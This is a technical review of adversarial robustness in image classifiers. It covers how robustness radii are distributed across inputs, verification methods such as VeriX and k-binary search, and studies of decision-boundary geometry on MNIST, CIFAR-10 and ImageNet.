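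This limits how large a robustness radius should be. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that people would assign to another class. If r*(x) is greater than h(x), the ball of radius r*(x) around x contains an input on which the network must be wrong. The goal should therefore be to raise r*(x) to h(x), which varies from image to image, and no further. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget on digits from different classes.

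Even a radius of exactly h(x) leaves errors outside the ball, because people do not judge similarity by an ℓp norm. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. A network whose output stays the same under every change of that size misclassifies the pineapple, but with a smaller radius, harmless noise may still change the output. A better distance is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer than images of other classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since any image could be classified by its nearest labelled neighbour.

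Overly robust networks still score well on the test set because standard datasets contain few of the images that would expose their errors. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and this feature survives an ℓ∞ change of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

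### How much of an image can be removed

Another way to measure an output-preserving change is by the area it destroys. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the smallest part of an image that is enough for the network's decision. A mask m marks the pixels to keep, and the method blurs everything else. For each area a, it finds the mask of that area that gives the highest class score:

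m_a = the mask of area a that maximises g(x blurred outside m).

The extremal perturbation is the mask that keeps the smallest area of the image, and so blurs the largest, while the score stays at or above τ. In most of the experiments, τ is the score of the untouched image, so the blurring must not lower the score at all.

The method uses gradient ascent, which cannot switch pixels directly between "keep" and "blur", so it lets each mask value vary between 0 and 1. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask values and penalises their difference from a list of zeros followed by ones, with the right number of each. The masks also have to be smooth, because Fong and Vedaldi had earlier found that an unrestricted search tends to produce odd patterns that work like adversarial perturbations and reveal little about which parts of the image matter.

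For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the area gave a higher score than keeping the whole image. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, keeping a larger area never lowered the best score, at least up to the extremal area. Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask could reach the threshold, but that holds only if the optimiser always finds the best mask. Because it may not, the area they report is an upper bound on the smallest area that would suffice. They also tested only six areas between 5% and 80%, and the result applies to blurring the background. Replacing it with another picture might well change the decision.

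### Proving that chosen pixels may vary

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) replaces the blur with every possible change up to a bound. It searches for a set of pixels that can all change by up to ε at once, in any combination, without changing the decision. The other pixels have to keep their values, and they serve as the explanation of the decision. The search chooses which pixels may vary, but the guarantee covers all changes to them within that bound.

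VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time. For each, it uses a verifier to check whether the decision stays the same when that pixel and all those already in the free set vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves this, the pixel joins the free set. Otherwise the pixel stays fixed, and VeriX keeps the verifier's counterexample to illustrate why that pixel matters.

The linear objective with weights (3, 4) and g(x) = 2 has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.286. If ε is 0.4, changing the first entry alone lowers g by at most 1.2, so VeriX lets it vary. Changing both entries lowers g by up to 2.8, which would make it negative, so the second entry has to stay fixed. If VeriX had started with the second entry, which lowers g by at most 1.6, it would have fixed the first instead. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least. It guarantees that no fixed pixel can be added to the free set,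 but a different order might give a larger free set.

On MNIST, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, VeriX fixed an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, leaving about three quarters free to vary. When it processed the pixels in random order, it fixed 294. Some of the fixed pixels were in the empty background, where a white stroke would have turned the digit into another one. This took almost three minutes per image on MNIST and 14 minutes on traffic signs, even though ε was only 0.5% for the signs. With a faster verifier that cannot resolve every case, VeriX took less than two minutes per digit but fixed 331 pixels. The guarantee is just as valid, because VeriX fixes any pixel that the verifier leaves unresolved.

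The free set, meaning the pixels that can all vary by up to ε without changing the network's decision, shrinks as ε grows. For one image of a 0, every pixel could vary by 1%, so that image's ℓ∞ radius is at least 0.01. When ε exceeds the radius, at least one pixel has to stay fixed, but some pixels in the same image could still take any value without changing the decision.

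## How much does the tolerable perturbation vary between inputs?

Robustness radii can differ greatly from one input to the next, even within one network. A single robust-accuracy figure hides most of this variation. Take two invented networks and five inputs that both classify correctly:

| | Radii of the five inputs | Robust accuracy at 0.01 | At 0.03 | At 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.020, 0.031, 0.033, 0.035, 0.036 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
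| Network B | 0.001, 0.060, 0.080, 0.110, 0.150 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Testing only at a perturbation budget of 0.03 can't distinguish network A from network B. But with a slightly larger budget, an attack succeeds on every input to network A, while network B has one input on which an attack succeeds with almost any budget.

Bosman and colleagues found a similar reversal between two real MNIST networks, mnist-net and relu_4_1024. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.012, which is common in verification research, mnist-net was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. They therefore recommend examining the radii across a set of inputs, which they call a robustness distribution. This gives the same kind of information as a robustness–perturbation curve, but they build it from proofs and leave out misclassified inputs.

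### Running several proofs at once

Bosman and colleagues tested 12 normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks on 100 training images and 100 test images. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the largest safe budget on a grid of 200 values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each budget tested requires a run of the verifier, which can take up to an hour before it times out. In ordinary bisection, the choice of each budget depends on the previous result, so the runs must be done one at a time.

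Their method, k-binary search, tests k budgets at the same time:

1. Divide the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts and start a verifier run at each dividing point.
2. If the verifier proves a budget safe, stop the runs at all smaller budgets, which must be safe too.
3. If it finds an adversarial example, stop the runs at all larger budgets, which must be unsafe.
4. Start new runs in the range that is left, and continue until the largest safe budget and the smallest unsafe one are neighbours on the grid.

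With k = 2, the first two budgets are about 0.13 and 0.27. If the attack finds an adversarial example at 0.13, the run at 0.27 is unnecessary. The table gives the average computation per training image.

| k | Verifier runs | Processor time (seconds) | Elapsed time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary bisection) | 12.7 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
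| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Bosman and colleagues chose k = 2, which needed the fewest runs. It finished about 30% sooner than ordinary bisection but used 25% more processor time. With k = 16, so many runs shared the computer's memory that the search slowed down again. Even with k = 2, one image took about three and a half hours of processor time, and the 12 networks together took more than 8,000 hours.

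Bisection over 200 values should need at most eight runs, but it needed more because many runs reached the time limit or ran out of memory, and the search then tried other budgets. Unanswered runs can also widen the gap between the bounds. Suppose the verifier proves 0.003 safe, gives no answer at 0.005 or 0.007, and finds an adversarial example at 0.009. The radius lies between 0.003 and 0.009, and Bosman and colleagues record the lower value. Unanswered runs widened the gap for only 61 of the 2,301 combinations of network and image, so for these networks the recorded values are nearly always within one grid step of the true radius.

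### The shape of the distribution

The mean radius on training images ranged from 0.030 to 0.073 across the 12 networks. A high mean did not guarantee a high minimum. One network had a mean of 0.072, but its least robust image had a recorded radius of 0.001, the lowest value on the grid. mnist-net had a lower mean, 0.042, but a higher minimum, 0.013.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. Under such a distribution, an input is as likely to have a radius below half the median as one above twice the median. Bosman and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted distribution.

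The choice of distribution matters most for the least robust inputs. For the network relu_9_200, the radii had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values has a median of 0.064, and 5% of inputs have a radius below 0.028. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 5% of inputs would have a radius below about 0.01, including 3% with a negative radius, which is impossible.

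Nevertheless, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported normal distributions in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). For 25 of the 34 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the radii of 100 correctly classified inputs passed a test for normality. But these radii were lower bounds from a fast verifier that cannot settle every case. On one small network they also computed nearly exact radii, which failed the test. The reported normality may therefore reflect the bounds more than the radii themselves, although the fast verifier's bounds for this small network also failed. Those bounds were between 44% and 100% of the nearly exact radii, apart from some that were zero.

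The log-normal fit is also uncertain. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images instead of 100 for some of the networks, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test no longer supported it. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values on a grid. The radii may also never have been quite log-normal, with 100 images being too few to show it. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, used about 1,000 images per network and concluded that the distribution is close to log-normal but not log-normal.

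### The same input in different networks

To see whether a small radius is a property of the image or of the network, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 over all pairs of networks on training images and 0.39 on test images. The highest value, 0.82, was for two six-layer networks on training images, and the lowest, 0.13, was for mnist-net and relu_4_1024 on test images.

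Some images are easier to perturb in general, but knowing which images are fragile for one network is not a reliable way to predict which are fragile for another. The adversarial examples and the wrong classes they led to also differed between networks.

Within each network, the distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which is encouraging for using measured radii to predict the robustness of new inputs. But the mean radius was lower on test images for 10 of the 12 networks and the same, to three decimal places, for the other two. All the networks were tested on nearly the same images, so the test images may have been a little harder.

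*A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) measured three of these networks on a larger sample of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. The training and test distributions differed significantly for mnist-net, but not for the other two networks. The larger sample also changed the comparison between mnist-net and relu_4_1024. At a budget of 0.012, mnist-net's lead shrank from seven percentage points to less than one (94.8% against 93.9%). At 0.04, its deficit grew from 17 points to more than 31 (40.4% against 71.9%). One hundred images are enough to show that the ranking depends on the budget, but not to measure the differences precisely.

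### Differences between classes

The larger study mainly aimed to compare classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues chose 100 images of each digit from each set and tested whether the radii of different digits followed the same distribution. On test images, the difference was significant for 33 to 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, depending on the network, so a network with good overall robustness can still be easy to attack on a particular digit. The pattern also varied between networks, so one network may be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different one.

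They then took images of the digit 9 and measured the distance to each of the other nine digits separately. For each target digit, the verifier has to prove that no perturbation within the budget makes the network classify the image as that digit. The distances also differed significantly between most target digits.

Separate distances are useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues give the example that mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit sign for a stop sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. A network with a small robustness radius might still be acceptable if small perturbations can cause only the milder mistake.

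### Adversarial training and harder datasets

Bosman and colleagues also measured adversarially trained networks and networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The table shows results on test images for some of their fully connected networks. Its MNIST network is the least robust of the original 12. "Gap" is the difference between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest one with a known adversarial example.

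| Network | Training | Mean lower bound | Mean gap | Images with unanswered budgets inside the gap | Images with no answer at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% | 0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 44% | 30% |
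| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 0.006 | 0.023 | 30% | 62% |

On MNIST, adversarial training raised the radii across the whole set of inputs, including those that were already robust. It also changed the shape of their distribution. For all four adversarially trained fully connected networks, the radii of the test images failed the log-normal test.

For the other datasets, the verifier left too many cases undecided to establish the shape of the distribution. On the adversarially trained GTSRB network in the table, the average gap is about twice the average lower bound. The missing answers are also unlikely to be random, because runs fail most often at budgets close to the true radius. Convolutional networks were even harder to verify. Those trained on GTSRB generally had lower bounds of zero, and Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB versions out of their further analysis.

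When proofs take too long, attacks can produce a distribution of upper bounds instead. Berger, Eberhardt and colleagues take this approach in *Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks*. ADA-research has published the paper's code and MNIST networks.

How much an attack distorts the distribution of radii depends on how its errors vary between inputs. If it overestimated every radius by 12%, the ranking of the inputs would stay the same and a log-normal distribution would remain log-normal. But Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured much larger errors on some images than on others. Such uneven errors can make the radii look more or less spread out than they are.

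### Small radii as a warning sign

Liu and colleagues found that inputs a network misclassifies tend to have much smaller radii than those it classifies correctly. The radius here is the distance at which the network's decision changes, whether or not that decision was right. They propose rejecting any input whose radius is below a threshold. The table shows the share of inputs rejected for a convolutional MNIST network, based on 100 misclassified and 100 correctly classified inputs.

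| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified, unaltered | FGSM with ε = 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each check needs only one verifier run, at the threshold itself, and took about a quarter of a second on this network.

The method works best against attacks that minimize the perturbation. These attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a tiny further change can reverse the decision again. FGSM's fixed-size step often lands farther from the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, FGSM examples and correctly classified inputs had the same average radius, 0.0017, so no radius threshold could separate them well.

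An attacker who knows about the check could go farther past the boundary. Liu and colleagues suggest a second check, which tests whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. This second check can only help if the radii of ordinary inputs are normally distributed, and for nine of their 34 networks those radii were not.

### Reducing the distribution to one number

A full distribution is awkward for ranking networks. In 2025, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, proposed summarising it by a low quantile. Their robustness margin (unrelated to the logit margin) is the budget ε_σ for which

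the share of correctly classified inputs with r* < ε_σ equals σ.

One can choose an acceptable failure rate, commonly 5%, and find the corresponding perturbation budget, whereas robust accuracy fixes the budget. For the two invented networks, a 20% failure rate gives a budget of 0.031 for A and 0.060 for B.

A sample of inputs gives only an estimate of the margin, so Kielhöfer and colleagues calculate a confidence interval in two ways. The first is to sort the radii and use the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of the interval. With 100 inputs and σ = 0.05, a 95% interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. This method requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it works poorly on small samples. With 20 random inputs, there is a 36% chance that none belongs to the least robust 5%, and then even the smallest radius in the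 sample overestimates the margin.

The second method fits a log-normal distribution to the radii and calculates the quantile from it. It uses every radius in the sample, so it needs a smaller sample. In repeated random samples from three MNIST networks, it reliably identified the more robust of two networks with about 100 inputs, while the first method needed at least 200. Each input takes several hours of processor time, so using fewer inputs reduces computation considerably.

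The saving depends on the log-normal distribution fitting the lower tail, where there are few inputs to check it. Kielhöfer and colleagues found that the fitted intervals consistently overlapped the reference value, but overlap is a lenient test when the intervals are wide. In the earlier thesis, Kielhöfer tried another estimator based on the log-normal assumption. It agreed with the reference only about 80% of the time, and Kielhöfer concluded that the assumption was too strong.

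A single quantile can also hide large differences. With σ = 0.05, mnist-net and relu_4_1024 came out equally robust, although the mean radius of relu_4_1024 on training images was over 70% larger. With σ = 0.5, relu_4_1024 would come out clearly more robust, because most of its radii are above 0.04 and most of mnist-net's are below it.

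## What do the distances show about the shape of the decision boundary?

The distance to the decision boundary varies far more between directions from the same input than between inputs. On standard CIFAR-10 networks, attacks typically cross the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 to 0.2, while random noise many times larger usually leaves the decision unchanged. A perfectly flat boundary would also produce this contrast, so the contrast alone does not show that the boundary has an unusual shape.

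### Random directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input with d entries. An attacker who moves straight towards it needs a perturbation of length r. A step in a random direction makes much less progress, because only its component perpendicular to the boundary counts. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, so each component is typically about 1/√d in size. A random step therefore has to be about r√d long to reach the boundary.

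A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and √3,072 is about 55. If a flat boundary is 0.2 away, a rough estimate of the distance to it in a random direction is 0.2 × 55, or about 11. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it, and the median distance among the others is about 16. Random noise of length 11 crosses the boundary about 16% of the time, and noise of length 5.5 about 2% of the time.

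*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases in between, where an attacker can choose the best perturbation but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear classifier, the distance is about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, this is only ten times the minimum, or about 2 in the CIFAR-10 example, so a perturbation confined to a random subspace can still be fairly short.

### From errors in noise to distances

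If the boundary is flat, the error rate in random noise is enough to calculate the distance. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x. The component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary is then also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when this component exceeds r, which happens with probability Φ(−r/σ). If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, then

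r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as the certified radius in randomized smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, it gives r = 0.23. The noise typically has length σ√d, which is 5.5 for CIFAR-10, so a 1% error rate on noise of that length implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as the networks' errors in noise would suggest, and explaining them doesn't require an unusual boundary shape. The adversarially trained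 network departed most from the line, with a boundary farther away than its errors in noise would suggest.

The formula works less well for single images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image classified as a poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached another class, the indri (a lemur), at 0.024. The distances PGD finds are upper bounds, so the true distances may be further below the line than the measured ones.

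Ford and colleagues derive a related result for boundaries of any shape from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how the normal distribution spreads around a set. If at least a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, with μ below one half, then half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape with the same error rate brings errors closer. The five networks they tested were already near the limit, so changing the boundary's shape alone would move errors very little farther from noisy images. Moving them much farther requires making fewer errors in noise. The theorem does not apply to the distance from the clean image, which can be smaller or larger.

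### Fifty perpendicular directions

The noise formula tests flatness only indirectly. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in many directions from the same image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the decision.
2. Find the shortest one that is perpendicular to the first.
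3. Continue with perturbations perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to 50.
4. Take the subspace spanned by the first n perturbations, choose 100 random directions within it, and use binary search to find the boundary along each.

The search found all 50 perturbations for every image. The table gives the percent accuracy of a standard network and an adversarially trained one at each ℓ2 perturbation length.

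| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

On the standard network, a perturbation of length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions changes every decision. A single flat boundary could not produce this, because once the first perturbation points straight at the boundary, every perpendicular direction runs parallel to it. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes for each image, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. Getting 50 directions requires at least some of the boundaries to bend, unless the search was far from finding the shortest perturbation each time.

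Within the subspaces, the distance along random directions also grew slowly and smoothly as dimensions were added. This is weaker evidence of bending, because the distance to a flat boundary would also grow slowly, in proportion to √n. The distances also exclude crossing points outside the allowed pixel range. For the standard network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had a crossing point within that range, and the excluded points were presumably farther away.

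Paiton and colleagues also measured the bending directly by calculating the boundary's curvature at points around 50 of the images. They used networks with smooth activation functions, since the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as the ellipse does around (1, 0), and negative where it bends away. Every boundary point had both kinds, in different directions. The standard network's average curvature tended to be negative. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved in the subspaces found by the attack than in random ones.

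Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. Standard and adversarially trained networks differed much more than two architectures trained the same way, even though one architecture was considerably larger. Adversarial training also usually increased the variety of wrong classes found around an image. On the smaller architecture, it did so for eight of the ten original classes.

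On MNIST, the boundary is close in far fewer directions than on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of length 2, a standard network's accuracy was 1.8% along the first direction, 48% along the third and 94% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues conclude that boundaries are close to natural inputs within large subspaces, but the evidence for this is much stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

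Even 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. *Neural Expansion* (2026) counts sensitive directions differently, using the slopes of the network's last hidden layer at the input. On a CIFAR-10 network, only 10 to 15 perpendicular directions had slopes clearly above zero. The boundary can still be close in a direction with a low slope, because the slope can change farther from the image, so this count may differ from the number of directions in which an attack succeeds. Both measurements still suggest that the boundary is close in at most dozens of directions, though the number could be a few hundred because Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 to save computation.

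### How much boundary there is

A complicated decision boundary has more surface area than a simple one. Measuring this area with a grid is impossible in an input space with thousands of dimensions, but *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates it from the number of points close to the boundary.

The share of random points that lie close to a decision boundary gives an estimate of the boundary's length. If a straight boundary of length 1 crosses a square with sides of length 1, about 2% of random points fall in the strip within 0.01 of it. Dividing 0.02 by the strip's width, also 0.02, gives the length, 1. A wavy boundary twice as long would have about 4% of the points near it. The same calculation works in higher dimensions if the strip is thin enough, with "volume" in place of length. To decide whether a point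 is close to the boundary, Burfitt and colleagues check whether FGSM can change its class with a small ℓ∞ budget.

One proposal is to measure in three regions: the whole input space, the space near the training images, and the space near points between classes. The result near the training images resembles a point on the robustness–perturbation curve at a very small budget, except that the starting points are random inputs near those images.

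Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Among convolutional networks, those with less boundary volume were more accurate on new images. For fully connected networks, the relationship changed with the dataset and the training method, so a small boundary volume is not a reliable sign of accuracy in general.

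The estimates depend on the attack, so if FGSM fails at a point near the boundary, the estimated volume will be too small. Burfitt and colleagues found that when training went on too long, gradients far from the boundary often became almost zero, which made FGSM much less effective away from the data. Gradient masking could therefore make a complicated boundary look simple.

### Does linearity explain the small distances?

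Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, so that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the output also grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the change stays the same size relative to the output, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

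They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if spread evenly. This shows that a higher dimension alone is not enough to reduce the change needed per pixel, though the experiment does not cover every way of adding inputs, because enlarging an image mostly repeats information it already has.

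Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is random noise, and the other half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noisy half. Moving an image to the boundary turns the black or white half grey, so a person would also find the result ambiguous.

Linearity still explains the large gap between random and worst-case distances, and Ford and colleagues' measurements fit it well. *Neural Expansion* found that training made a small MNIST network more linear. After training, a linear approximation stayed accurate about twice as far as before in the most sensitive directions, and three times as far in the least sensitive ones. But linearity cannot explain why the boundary is 0.2 away rather than 2, because a flat boundary can be at any distance.

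### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary leans towards the data in directions where the data hardly vary. Suppose every input of one class is at (1, 0) and every input of the other is at (−1, 0). Any boundary of the form x₁ + kx₂ = 0 classifies all of them correctly, because x₂ is always zero. Its distance from the inputs is 1/√(1 + k²):

| k | Angle of tilt | Distance to the boundary | Accuracy |
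|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 100% |
| 10 | 84° | 0.10 | 100% |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.01 | 100% |

With a large k, a tiny change to x₂ flips the decision, although x₂ has nothing to do with the class. This sensitivity doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary data, because no ordinary input has such a change.

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, but the effect remains. Tanay and Griffin calculate it for normally distributed data that are 1,000 times narrower in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the narrow direction changes only 0.2% of the decisions but brings the boundary about six times closer to the centre of each class.

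When Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With strong regularisation, the classifier was only about 4° from a simple one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. With weak regularisation, the angle grew to 83° because the classifier used low-variance directions to fit individual training images. Its test error rose, and its adversarial perturbations looked like faint random noise, as they do for deep networks. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

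Rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance produced an extreme case. Some directions contained only rounding errors, which the rescaling magnified enormously. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its decisions.

For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin offer tilting only as a hypothesis. Paiton and colleagues' results are hard to explain with one tilted boundary, since a flat boundary has only one shortest direction, however far it tilts. Several class boundaries would have to tilt in different directions, or one would have to bend. A more direct test would check whether the boundary is closest in the directions where the data vary least.

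### Features that separate the classes

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary in separate directions and proposed a different explanation. They argue that a network creates a boundary only along features that help separate the classes in its training data, and becomes almost insensitive to everything else.

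The first experiment used a network trained on artificial data with 100 dimensions, of which one separated the two classes and the other 99 contained noise. The table gives the median distance to the decision boundary when DeepFool could move inputs only in certain directions.

| Allowed directions | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 perpendicular directions | 12.4 |
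| A random three-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the separating direction | 102 |

The boundary was five times farther in the best of the noise directions than in the separating direction. For the random subspace in the third row, the formula r√(d/m) predicts a distance of about 14. The measured distance is twice that, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew only one such subspace, and a single draw can easily differ this much from the average.

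Nobody knows in advance which features separate the classes in real images, so the researchers measured the distance to the boundary along different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

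The pattern on MNIST and ImageNet counts against boundary tilting as a general explanation. Images vary least at high frequencies, so tilting along low-variance directions should bring the boundary closest there. CIFAR-10 fits tilting somewhat better, but its boundary is also close in some higher-variance directions.

The data determine most of the pattern in distances across frequencies. To test whether a network's architecture could also make it more sensitive to some frequencies than others, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one.

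They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It became insensitive to high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three percentage points lower than that of a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the originals was just 27% accurate on the filtered images. Its decision boundary depended on high-frequency features, even though they were barely needed for accurate classification.

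Another artificial dataset shows that a network can learn a close boundary when a more distant one is available. Either of two features could separate its classes. The first was very small and separated them with a straight boundary. Along the second, the classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart, so a boundary halfway between the stripes would have been 5 units from every input. While the first feature was smaller than about 0.2, the network used the stripes. Once it exceeded 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the straight boundary, which was only about 0.5 from the inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours solutions in which straight paths connect inputs of the same class.

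Small changes to the training data can move the boundary a long way. In adversarial training, for example, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, but the distance to the boundary grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network after replacing only 100 training images with adversarial versions. The boundary moved much farther from those images in the direction of the original perturbations, but it changed far less around other images.

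These experiments explain which directions have small margins better than they explain the size of the margins. In the striped example, the distance is small because the network relied on a small feature. The same may be true of natural images, but showing this would require knowing how far each useful feature separates the classes.

### The classes are far apart

Small margins would be unavoidable if images of different classes were nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in each dataset. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 4% to 24% larger. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted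 ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a handful of images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. For SVHN, they exclude three of 73,257 images.

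A decision boundary halfway between two classes is at least half their separation away from every image. On CIFAR-10 that distance would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Siedel and colleagues found that the mean distance for a standard network was 0.0052, about a twentieth of that. The networks' boundaries are much closer to the images than the class separation in these datasets requires.

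Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Moving an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the decision stays the same. The proof works for any norm.

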